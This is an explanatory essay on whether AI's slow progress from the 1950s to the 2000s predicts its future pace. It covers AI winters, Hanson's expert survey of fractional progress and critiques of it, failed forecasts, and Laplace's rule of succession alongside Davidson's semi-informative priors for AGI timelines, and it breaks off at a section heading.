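# Whether AI's slow first fifty years predict its future pace, and how to forecast breakthroughs from maturing technologies

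## The slow decades and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to get machines to do what people do with their minds, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. Its founders named the field in 1955 and held its first research meeting in 1956. Over roughly the next fifty years, they and their successors fell far short of what they had hoped for. People disagree about whether that half-century is a good guide to how fast AI will progress in the decades after it. If fifty years of work by able people brought the goal only slightly closer, the rest of the way might take centuries. But if they lacked something they needed, such as fast computers, their slow progress is poor evidence of how fast the field will move once it has it. AI has moved much faster since the 2010s, but this has not settled the dispute, because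 people still disagree about what changed and whether it will last.

The goal in question is usually human-level AI, roughly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. The term is imprecise. Katja Grace, in her notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014) on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that a machine that matches a person at any price is very different from one that does so at a person's wage. She adds that the first machine to match people at every mental skill would probably be far better than people at many of them.

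The slow record also covers only one route to that goal, engineered AI, which people build from designed programs and learning methods. The alternative is to copy a particular brain and run the copy on a computer. That would depend on brain scanning and neuroscience, and the history of engineered AI is weak evidence about how quickly those will advance.

### Dartmouth and the first disappointment

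In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month summer study by ten people at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought one summer was enough for a significant advance on at least one of these goals.

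The field's founders conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of existing machines. Much of the later dispute is about whether they were right that the field lacked ideas more than hardware.

The foundation gave $7,500, and the early results were encouraging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported at Dartmouth on work that included the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia*. From 1962 the US military's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), funded large AI laboratories and for years asked for few immediate applications, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The leading researchers mostly favoured a symbolic approach, in which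 they wrote facts and rules in a logical notation and the program searched through chains of them for an answer.

By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outsider's view of AI, and its chairman commissioned one from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) found that most of the researchers Lighthill consulted were disappointed with the field's progress. Machine translation had cost enormous sums and produced very little of use. He judged the large expenditure on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and thought that machines able to read handwriting were out of reach. Robot builders were struggling to achieve hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn.

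His main general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program searching for a sequence of steps has ten choices at each step. Five steps make 100,000 sequences and ten steps make ten billion, so a computer that runs ten times faster can search only one step further ahead. Lighthill reported that people working on theorem-proving had seen this growth cancel out the gains from faster machines. He thought it also limited learning methods for speech to vocabularies of about ten words. If he was right, faster hardware alone would not have been enough, at least for programs that search blindly. The argument applies less to methods that learn which branches to ignore.

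The successes Lighthill found were narrow. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings. It worked because its makers had built detailed knowledge of chemistry into it. McCarthy replied in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that Lighthill had missed what the field was for. But McCarthy also called AI "only moderately successful" so far, with solid progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical ones.

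Britain's academic establishment, including the body that funded research, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to the Chilton Computing archive's overview of Lighthill's report. In the United States, Congress had already told the Defense Department in 1969 to fund only research with a direct military use, and DARPA moved money out of robotics after Lighthill's report. Popular histories call the years from about 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period of lost funding and interest.

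Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, disputes this in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. He counted members of the main American special-interest group for AI and found 1,241 in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a crude proxy for research activity, since some members presumably joined only for the newsletter, but this growth would be unlikely if researchers had deserted the field. A lack of researchers therefore seems a weak explanation for AI's slow progress in the 1970s.

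### The expert-system boom and the longer slump

Researchers concluded from these disappointments that a program needs a great deal of knowledge. In the 1980s they turned this idea into a product, the expert system. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down their know-how as if-then rules, ran the rules on test cases, and went back to the specialist about the mistakes. The showpiece was XCON, which worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

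Funding then grew, partly because of fear of a Japanese national computing project. In 1983 DARPA announced a ten-year, $1 billion programme. The National Research Council puts total US federal funding for AI research at $106 million in 1984 and $274 million in 1988. Some insiders were already nervous. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the big projects failed, the companies folded and nobody could get a grant for anything with AI in its name. He said some people were calling this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists then feared.

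Something close to it happened. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists had to hire other scarce specialists to maintain them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. The systems were also brittle, and a small change in practice could make one useless. General-purpose workstations destroyed the market for the expensive specialised computers that many AI programs ran on. DARPA abandoned its driverless military vehicle at the end of 1987.

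The most ambitious attempt to build AI that wasn't narrow was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the 1980s. Lenat hoped that once people had typed in enough everyday knowledge, which he estimated would take about 2,000 person-years, the system could learn everything else by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules but has not reached that point.

Haigh describes this period as a two-decade slump and the real AI winter. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, from 1995 to 2010. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and bottomed out around 1999. But he notes in another column for Communications of the ACM that the loss of faith in the old methods also made room for new ones.

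### What "slow" means

AI plainly fell short of its founders' promises and missed the deadlines some of them had set. But whether a field misses a promise depends on how unrealistic the promise was as well as on how fast the field moved. Haigh observes that people made over-optimistic forecasts about graphics, databases and scientific computing in the same era, and that those fields eventually surpassed those forecasts.

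How much progress AI made towards human ability depends on which ability is measured. Chess programs improved fairly steadily from what Lighthill judged an experienced amateur's level in the early 1970s to beating the world champion in 1997. No robot appeared that could do the housework. Bostrom's general lesson, in Grace's summary, is that tasks people find intellectually demanding, like board games, turned out to be easy for AI, while tasks people find effortless, like recognising objects, turned out to be hard. Someone who chose chess as the yardstick in 1956 would have been badly mistaken by the end of the century, thinking the field was most of the way to human-level AI. Steady progress on one task is therefore not a safe measure of progress towards human-level AI either.

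A third way to judge AI's progress is by its economic effect. The National Research Council argues that by the 1990s AI's main commercial successes were hard to see because companies had built them into larger programs. For example, Microsoft put a probabilistic model of what the user was trying to do behind the help assistant in Office 97. US patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the rules on patenting algorithms account for some of that increase. These are signs of a useful and growing branch of software, which is still far from the general replacement of human thinking that the early enthusiasts had in mind.

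Any forecast depends heavily on which measure of progress the forecaster chooses. Chess ratings give a rising line to extrapolate, but a measure of housework gives a flat line at zero, which is compatible with almost any arrival date.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Outputs alone are incomplete evidence because researchers had very different resources at different times. In *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, Henshall (2023) attributes AI progress to three inputs.

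Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. In 1957, the Perceptron Mark I, an early neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the connections between simulated neurons), learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. Its training took about 700,000 arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, about thirty billion billion times as many.

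Data means the examples a system learns from. The Perceptron had six, while Meta's 2023 language model LLaMA learned from a huge body of text, two-thirds of it gathered from the web by a non-profit organisation. No laboratory in 1957 could have bought such a collection at any price. Lenat's typists were in effect trying to write a substitute by hand.

Algorithms are the methods programs use. In the early 1970s several teams in the same DARPA programme worked on speech recognition, and most of them gave their programs information about grammar, the speaker and the likely topic. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, instead relied on statistics about how likely one word is to follow another. Their program soon outperformed its rivals. Better algorithms let researchers reach the same result with less compute or data, which is what people mean by algorithmic progress.

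For most of the slow period, researchers worked mainly on the third input. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research organisation Epoch, told Henshall that until about 2010 they concentrated on new techniques rather than on how much compute went into training. Compute still grew because chips kept getting cheaper, but few people were deliberately trying to increase it.

The later history of the Bakers' method, as the National Research Council tells it, shows how the inputs can depend on one another. At IBM in the late 1970s, the Bakers had a program that recognised continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary, but it needed about an hour on a mainframe to decode one sentence. They founded a company in 1982 and supported it with simpler products and government contracts. Late in 1993 they realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough, and in July 1997 they launched a dictation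 program with a 23,000-word vocabulary. Customers would have seen very little progress for two decades before a working product appeared.

The fast desktop computer was an enabling technology here, meaning one that another invention needs before it can work, as aeroplanes needed light engines. The Bakers also improved their software over those years, so faster hardware explains only part of their success. The example also comes from a history of government funding's successes, which is less likely to include methods that got fast computers and still failed.

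### Base rates and the four positions

Forecasters who distrust such stories often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If each year from 1957 to 2006 counts as one case, the base rate for human-level AI is zero in fifty, which makes it look remote. If the cases are instead the over-optimistic forecasts that computer scientists made in the 1960s, human-level AI looks merely overdue, because Haigh's examples suggest that a fair number of those forecasts came true late. Calculating the rates doesn't show which class is the right one, and much of the disagreement is about which past cases resemble the one at hand.

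Four positions have come out of this:

- The slow record predicts a slow future, because researchers covered only a small part of the distance in fifty years and the rest will take correspondingly long.
- A long run of failures justifies, by itself, only a modest probability of success in the coming years, one that is well short of confidence but also well above zero.
- Researchers lacked computing power, so what they achieved on feeble machines is a poor guide to what they can achieve on strong ones.
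- Breakthroughs come when the last missing component matures, and until then an invention can look hopeless even while everything it needs is steadily improving.

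## The view that a slow record predicts a slow future

The best-known calculation behind this view comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he attended a conference on probability methods in AI, a field he had known for two decades. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences as true and about 8% as describing something important in the video. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem, and he wondered how far the field had come toward human ability since he entered it.

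### Hanson's question and the answers

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his own area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. The few veterans he asked at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he put the same question to experts in other subfields at talks and workshops. He asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can pick out a part that did well and treat it as the whole field.

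| Subfield | Who answered, and when | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013; Henry Kautz, 2016 | At or past human level from the start | Not given |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in last five years |
| Probability methods | Hanson and a few colleagues, 2012 | 5–10% | None |
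| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster in last two or three years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in last five years |
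| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | Not given |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling) is the outlier. Most of the other answers lie between 5 and 10%.

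The answers Hanson collected about pace changed over time. The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one report of acceleration, but the table below it marks four. All four came from the six people who commented on pace in 2014 or later, while the reports of no acceleration all date from 2012. So "no noticeable acceleration" is a fair summary of only the earlier answers. This is only a hint that something had changed, because Hanson asked few people and chose them by whom he happened to meet.

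### From percentages to centuries

Hanson extrapolates from fractional progress. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance to its goal in *T* years and keeps the same pace, it needs *T*/*f* years in total, of which *T*/*f* − *T* remain. A field that covered 5% in twenty years needs 400 years in total, with 380 remaining. At 10% the total is 200 years, and at 1% it is 2,000. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and maybe a great many centuries.

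He calls this an outside view, meaning a forecast from a field's general record rather than from any theory of how its problems will get solved. It is attractive because researchers can answer from experience, without having to imagine a machine nobody has built.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, used the answers to estimate a date for human-level AI. It assumed that progress would continue at its average pace so far and that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392. An answer of 5% progress in the 20 years before 2012 produces this figure, because the full distance would then take 400 years, of which 28 had passed by 2020. Hanson thought such a date might be too early, since an AI with broad human ability probably needs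 human-level skill in most subfields, and half of them would still fall short at the median date.

In a larger survey in 2016, AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers. The median of the 107 answers it used was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample.

Much of the gap comes from who answered. Hanson asked only people with twenty years in their field, while the 2016 researchers reported progress since they had started, which for most of them was less than ten years. AI Impacts split the answers by experience. Answers from researchers with under ten years in their subfield implied a median of 24 years from 2020, compared with 86 for those with at least ten years and 142 for those with at least twenty. Only eight people were in the most experienced group.

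This pattern has at least two possible explanations. Most of the progress may have been recent, so newcomers saw only the fast part. Consistent with this, 67% of respondents in the 2016 survey said their subfield was speeding up. Or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, as AI Impacts also suggests.

A third possibility is that researchers give similar modest percentages however long they have worked, which would produce this kind of pattern. Suppose that two researchers in 2016 both feel that "about 10%" sounds right. If one has worked for five years, the formula gives a total of 50 years, with 41 left in 2020. If the other has worked for twenty, it gives 200 years, with 176 left. The forecast would then partly reflect how long each researcher had worked.

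Experience doesn't explain the whole gap, since 142 is still well below 372. The 2016 survey left out analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, where Hanson had found slow progress. But with eight people in one group and about fifteen in the other, some of the remaining gap may be due to chance.

### Why the pace might hold

Extrapolating from the past requires a reason to think the future will resemble it. Hanson's reason, given in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big advances rather than many small ones.

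Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is two hundred years. If it depends on one major discovery that could come at any time, the chance of getting it is about 0.5% each year, or 2.5% over five years. If it needs thousands of small improvements, the delays and lucky breaks mostly average out. The total time is then two hundred years, give or take perhaps 10%, and the chance of finishing in the next five years is close to zero.

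Hanson thinks the second picture is closer to the truth. Studies of innovation find that most of it consists of small improvements, with an occasional big one. He gives the example of locomotives, where the record of the best one at each date is a fairly smooth line. Big ideas also need many small matching ones before they work. He expects intelligence to be similar, a large collection of tools that are each good for some things, with no simple core to discover. He said he could change his mind if shown single innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

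Hanson's best numerical evidence is the distribution of citations, which looks much the same in every academic field, with a few heavily cited papers making up a small share of the total. This seems a weak measure of a technology, because citations record how researchers divide credit, and a paper's share of the credit may differ greatly from its effect on what machines can do. Hanson allowed that fields might differ in lumpiness in some more fundamental way.

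Small steps can also have large effects. In Hanson's own account of human origins, our ancestors' brains improved modestly over a long period in several respects, such as watching and copying others. Once these improvements crossed a threshold, humans could accumulate culture, and the effects were sudden and enormous.

Hanson also argues that the excitement about AI is familiar. In 1983 he was a physics graduate student who read about dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that machines were close to outthinking people, and left for Silicon Valley. He writes in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He told AI Impacts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was a real jump but no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He thinks experienced researchers are better at listing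 the simplifying assumptions that made such a success possible, so they are less inclined to think a machine that can do one hard thing can do everything.

### Failed predictions and first steps

AI's early leaders made many overoptimistic predictions that sceptics can cite. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

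In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some by experts and some by journalists and other outsiders. Over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. The experts' dates were much like everyone else's, and the predictions that had already failed were much like those still open. If forecasters in different decades all say "about twenty years", the date probably depends more on how people make forecasts than on the state of the technology.

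A history of missed deadlines is a good reason to distrust short forecasts, but it doesn't support long ones. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took 39 years to come true, about four times as long as they said. Stretching Simon's twenty-year forecast by the same factor would give 2045. A correction based on one case is unreliable, but this one shows that missed deadlines are compatible with a wait of decades as well as one of centuries.

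Forecasters can also underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Someone who moved every AI forecast later would have done badly over that period, but eighteen months is a short test, and these results don't show that human-level AI is near.

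In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection to the optimists. He argued that researchers kept treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence, though it gave no assurance that further steps would get there. He credited the name "first-step fallacy" to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the fallacy to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

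The chemistry program DENDRAL shows what Dreyfus had in mind. Adding more chemistry would never have taught it to hold a conversation.

Dreyfus's point about the first-step fallacy is also a reason to be less confident in Hanson's straight-line extrapolation. A researcher who says that a field is 5% of the way there assumes that its current approach can succeed. If it can't, the wait could be longer than 400 years, because the first 5% wasn't progress. It could also be much shorter, if somebody finds another approach.

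### Whether the percentages can bear the arithmetic

Nobody has a unit for measuring how far AI is from human ability, so each researcher has to invent a scale, and the forecast depends on which one they choose. For example, $1,000 growing by 10% a year takes about 48 years to reach $100,000, roughly a tenth of the way to $1 million. It reaches $1 million after about 72 years, because the last nine-tenths of the money arrives in the final 24. A saver who extrapolated in a straight line from year 48 would have predicted about 480 years in total, while one who counted each doubling as an equal step would have forecast accurately.

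Critics of Hanson's estimate have used this point to argue that it leads to an absurd conclusion. During the twenty years that his first respondents were judging, the compute available to AI researchers grew by a factor of about a thousand. Extrapolating those years in a straight line assumes that each further 5% requires another thousandfold increase. The 372 years to human-level AI contain 18.6 periods of twenty years, so compute would have to grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁶.

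A more careful version starts from the falling price of compute. If the price keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, a given budget will buy about 10⁴⁸ times as much compute after 372 years. World economic growth of 3.5% a year would multiply the budget by more than 10⁵, for a combined increase of at least 10⁵³. Training the 2020 language model GPT-3 took around 10²³ operations, so the largest training run in 2392 would use about 10⁷⁶ operations.

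The critics point out that this much computation is far more than evolution needed to produce human brains. It is also more than ordinary computers could perform with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth, even at the theoretical limit of efficiency. They acknowledge that nobody could build such machines. They conclude that human-level AI can't plausibly need that much compute, so the percentages must start to climb faster as the inputs grow.

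They also make a comparison with animals. Most people would probably judge an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities to be much less than 90% of the way to human level. Yet more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans had passed when chimpanzees appeared, and a human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's. Someone judging evolution by its visible results would have recorded very little progress until almost the end.

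Hanson's projection already allows for growth in compute. His respondents lived through rapid growth in computing, and extrapolating from "current rates of progress" assumes that this growth will continue. The critics dispute the idea that each multiplication of compute will keep producing the same small amount of progress for centuries. If compute stopped growing, their argument would give no reason to expect acceleration, and progress might even fall below a straight-line projection.

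A defender could answer that more compute wouldn't help. If researchers wouldn't know how to build human-level AI even on an infinitely fast computer, future computing power is irrelevant, and the ideas will still take 372 years. Hanson can't easily give that reply, because he has suggested elsewhere that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, since faster machines let researchers try more ideas. The critics sent him a draft of their argument and received no response.

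The *reductio* is a strong argument against an estimate of four centuries, but a weaker one against estimates of just over a century. The 142 years implied by the most experienced researchers of 2016 would lead to a training run of about 10⁴³ operations, which the critics regard as extremely high but more arguable.

### Language, analogy and grasping since the survey

People can also check a straight-line forecast before 2392. Cardie's answer implies that from 2013 to 2026, natural language processing would cover another 13% of the distance. Mitchell's implies about 3.5% for analogical reasoning from 2012, and Dollar's implies well under 1% for robotic grasping from 2014.

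Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the oldest answers in a comment under Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. To test analogy, he gave a language model from OpenAI ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. The model got nine right. On language, he thought the field had gained much more than 20% in about a decade, and that it was getting hard to name a language task at which models were worse than people.

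The person who ran this informal check already thought Hanson's method unreasonable, and ten letter puzzles cover only a small part of what people do with analogies. But progress in language had clearly been faster than the projected one percentage point a year, and the models have become far more capable since.

Grasping is harder to judge. Christiano thought that it had probably come at least another 10% of the way in a decade and that robots might be near human level in simulation, though simulated hands don't face the conditions of a real kitchen. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who believes that a runaway acceleration of AI has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem, but he still unloads his own dishwasher.

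That contrast is more favourable to Hanson than the language results are. He argued that human-level AI needs human-level skill across most subfields, and physical skills seem to be lagging. Even so, the survey's percentages did not predict which fields would move quickly, since Mitchell's figure for analogy and Legault's for robotics were both 5%.

In the same discussion, Zack Davis recalls another of Hanson's predictions, that AI would be able to use Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of everyday knowledge, well before it could use ordinary human writing. But language models learned from ordinary writing first. Davis warns that picking out old statements like this after the fact is far too subjective to count as a forecasting record.

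### What Hanson has said since

In 2019 Hanson still thought that human-level AI was at least a century away. He knew that researchers usually said forty or fifty years when asked directly for a date, but he trusted their accounts of past progress more. He pointed out that people who were asked when most workers would lose their jobs gave dates about twice as far off as people who were asked when computers would be able to do almost everything. He thinks abstract questions about the distant future encourage simple theories, while researchers who have spent twenty years on one problem are well aware of the obstacles.

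After GPT-3, Hanson put his median date at roughly 2150, said he was "pretty sure" it wouldn't be within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. By then he was using more than the survey. He also looked at who gets paid for contributing to the world economy, and found that AI's share was very low and rising very slowly. This measure is hard to inflate with an impressive demonstration, but it may show progress late because companies take time to reorganise their work around a new technology.

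In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he added a deadline. He argues that innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that falling birth rates will eventually shrink the economy. He assumes thirty more years of growth, followed by a permanent decline. If the economy has been doubling every *D* years and then halves every *H* years, the decline produces as much innovation as *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) further years of growth. With a doubling time of 23.9 years and a halving time of 60, the total, including the first thirty years, is about 73 years' worth. His other assumptions about fertility give about 58 and 92. He thinks achieving human-level AI with that much innovation will be "quite a challenge". The calculation estimates how much innovation is left, but whether it is enough still depends on a judgement of how far away human-level AI is.

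Hanson is also wary of claims that the present is exceptional. He writes in *this time is always different* that most of the many big changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented by some measure. Aaronson proposes a test that is harder to dismiss. He imagines sending the news of September 2026 back twenty years and asks whether a sceptic of 2006 would have taken it for the start of an AI take-off. He was such a sceptic, and his answer is yes. This is one person's judgement of his earlier self, but the test guards against downgrading each achievement once a machine has managed it.

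Hanson told AI Impacts that past experience, on which his extrapolation relies, is a good guide only while the field stays in a similar "regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. His first respondents described the years from about 1992 to 2012, when few researchers were deliberately trying to increase the compute their programs used. Companies now spend heavily to increase it, so at least the tools and incentives have changed.

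## What a long run of failures implies by itself

The people Hanson asked had to judge how far AI had come toward human ability. A forecaster who distrusts such judgements can use only the record of failed attempts to build human-level AI. After fifty years of failure, the standard formula for a record like this still gives a 28% chance of success in the next twenty years. More careful versions give a lower chance, though usually still a few percent.

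### Laplace's rule

The formula is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow. It treats each day or year as a trial with the same chance of success, *p*. Because *p* is unknown, the rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. Each failure then makes high values of *p* less plausible.

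Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the rule using billiard balls. The first ball, the marker, is equally likely to stop anywhere along the table. Its distance from the left end, as a share of the table's length, is *p*. Each later ball is a trial that succeeds if the ball stops to the left of the marker. After *n* failures, all *n* balls lie to the marker's right.

If we now roll *m* more balls, there are *n* + *m* + 1 on the table, and each new ball is as likely as any other to be furthest left. At least one new ball succeeds if and only if the ball furthest left is new. So the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is 1/(*n* + 2) for a single trial.

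Calculus gives the same answer. The chance of *n* failures in a row, averaged over all values of *p*, is the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*n* + 1). Dividing the chance of *n* + *m* failures by the chance of *n* failures gives the chance that the next *m* attempts also fail, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success in those *m* attempts is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

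Each year from 1957 to 2006 counts as one failure for AI, which makes fifty. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance of success at 1/52, or about 2%, in the next year and at 20/71, or 28%, within the next twenty. The chance reaches 50% after 51 years, so the rule amounts to expecting a run of failures to last about as long again as it already has.

### The trouble with the first year

With no record at all (*n* = 0), the rule gives a one-half chance of success on the next trial. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that this fits AI badly. At the start of the field, the rule would have given a 50% chance of human-level AI within a year and 91% within ten. Even the researchers who proposed the Dartmouth meeting hoped for much less.

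The rule's early optimism also inflates later forecasts, because even fifty failures only partly offset it. In a later note, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson gives the example of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper. When it went up in 2003, the rule would have put the chance of its collapsing within a year at 50%. People knew the risk was much lower because of what they already knew about buildings.

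The mistake comes from the uniform prior. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this prior treats a *p* between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many processes rarely succeed, but it is hard to think of why anything would succeed almost exactly 34.56% of the time. Very small values of *p* should therefore get more weight than the rule gives them.

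The forecast also depends on how long each trial lasts. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the chance of human-level AI within the field's first decade falls from 91% to 83%. With one-month trials, it rises to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in a region for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a two-thirds chance of another decade without an earthquake. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, about 52%.

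Sevilla and Erdil stop dividing time into trials and instead use a hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next moment or period, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of getting through a time *t* without the event is *e*^(−λ*t*). Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster must again average over its possible values. If no event has occurred in a time *T*, their estimate of the chance of none in a further time *t* is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). The chance of at least one event is therefore *t*/(*T* + *t*), whatever unit of time is used. Laplace's rule gives the same result when each trial becomes infinitely short.

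For fifty years of failure and twenty more years, this version gives 20/70, or 28.6%, and the original gives 28.2%, so the unit of time hardly matters after a long record. But the new formula still gives high odds of early success. After a single year of failure, it gives a 91% chance of success in the following ten. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this and warn against using the rule when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

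### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose how likely the first one was to succeed. He forecasts "AGI", by which he means human-level AI that costs no more than a human would. His version of the rule has four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, *f*, which is the chance of success on the first trial
- the number of virtual successes, which sets how quickly failures change the forecaster's mind
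- the regime start-time, before which failures don't count
- the trial definition, which could be a calendar year or some amount of research or computing

Virtual successes are imaginary results that stand in for what the forecaster believed beforehand. Laplace's formula for the chance of success after *n* real failures, 1/(*n* + 2), assumes one virtual success and one virtual failure. With one virtual success and 299 virtual failures, the first-trial probability is 1/300, and the chance of success on the next trial after *n* real failures is 1/(300 + *n*). In general, if the first-trial probability is *f*, that chance is 1/(1/*f* + *n*), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

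The years from 1957 to 2020 count as 64 failed trials, and the years from 2021 to 2036 are another 16 trials. With *f* = 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Laplace's rule gives 20% for the same period.

The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the less a run of failures lowers the estimate. Suppose that *f* is 1/100 and fifty years of failure follow. The estimate for the next year falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson prefers a value between 0.5 and 1, because the people who started the field had neither strong evidence about its exact difficulty nor grounds to think that it must be either very easy or nearly impossible. The number of virtual successes makes little difference when *f* is small.

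The choice of *f* matters much more. Assuming one virtual success, the table compares the chance of success within 16 years when there is no record of failure with the same chance after 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | Next 16 years, no failures yet | Next 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
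| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.53% | 0.52% |

The failures greatly lower the forecast of someone who started with Laplace's optimism, but barely change the forecast of someone who started out thinking that AGI would take centuries. At *f* = 1/300, the whole history of the field to 2020 lowers a 16-year forecast by less than one percentage point. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 can't have reached that figure mainly from the failures. Even before research began, they must have expected a very long wait, or they must be using other evidence.

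This model also shows how two people can agree on the typical wait but disagree about the near future. With *f* = 1/300, the model gives a 50% chance of success within 363 years of 2020, very close to the 372 years AI Impacts calculated from Hanson's survey. But it spreads the probability over a wide range of dates, so it still gives a 4% chance by 2036 and a 22% chance within a century. Hanson expects thousands of small steps to average out, which would make both chances almost zero.

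### Where the first-trial probability comes from

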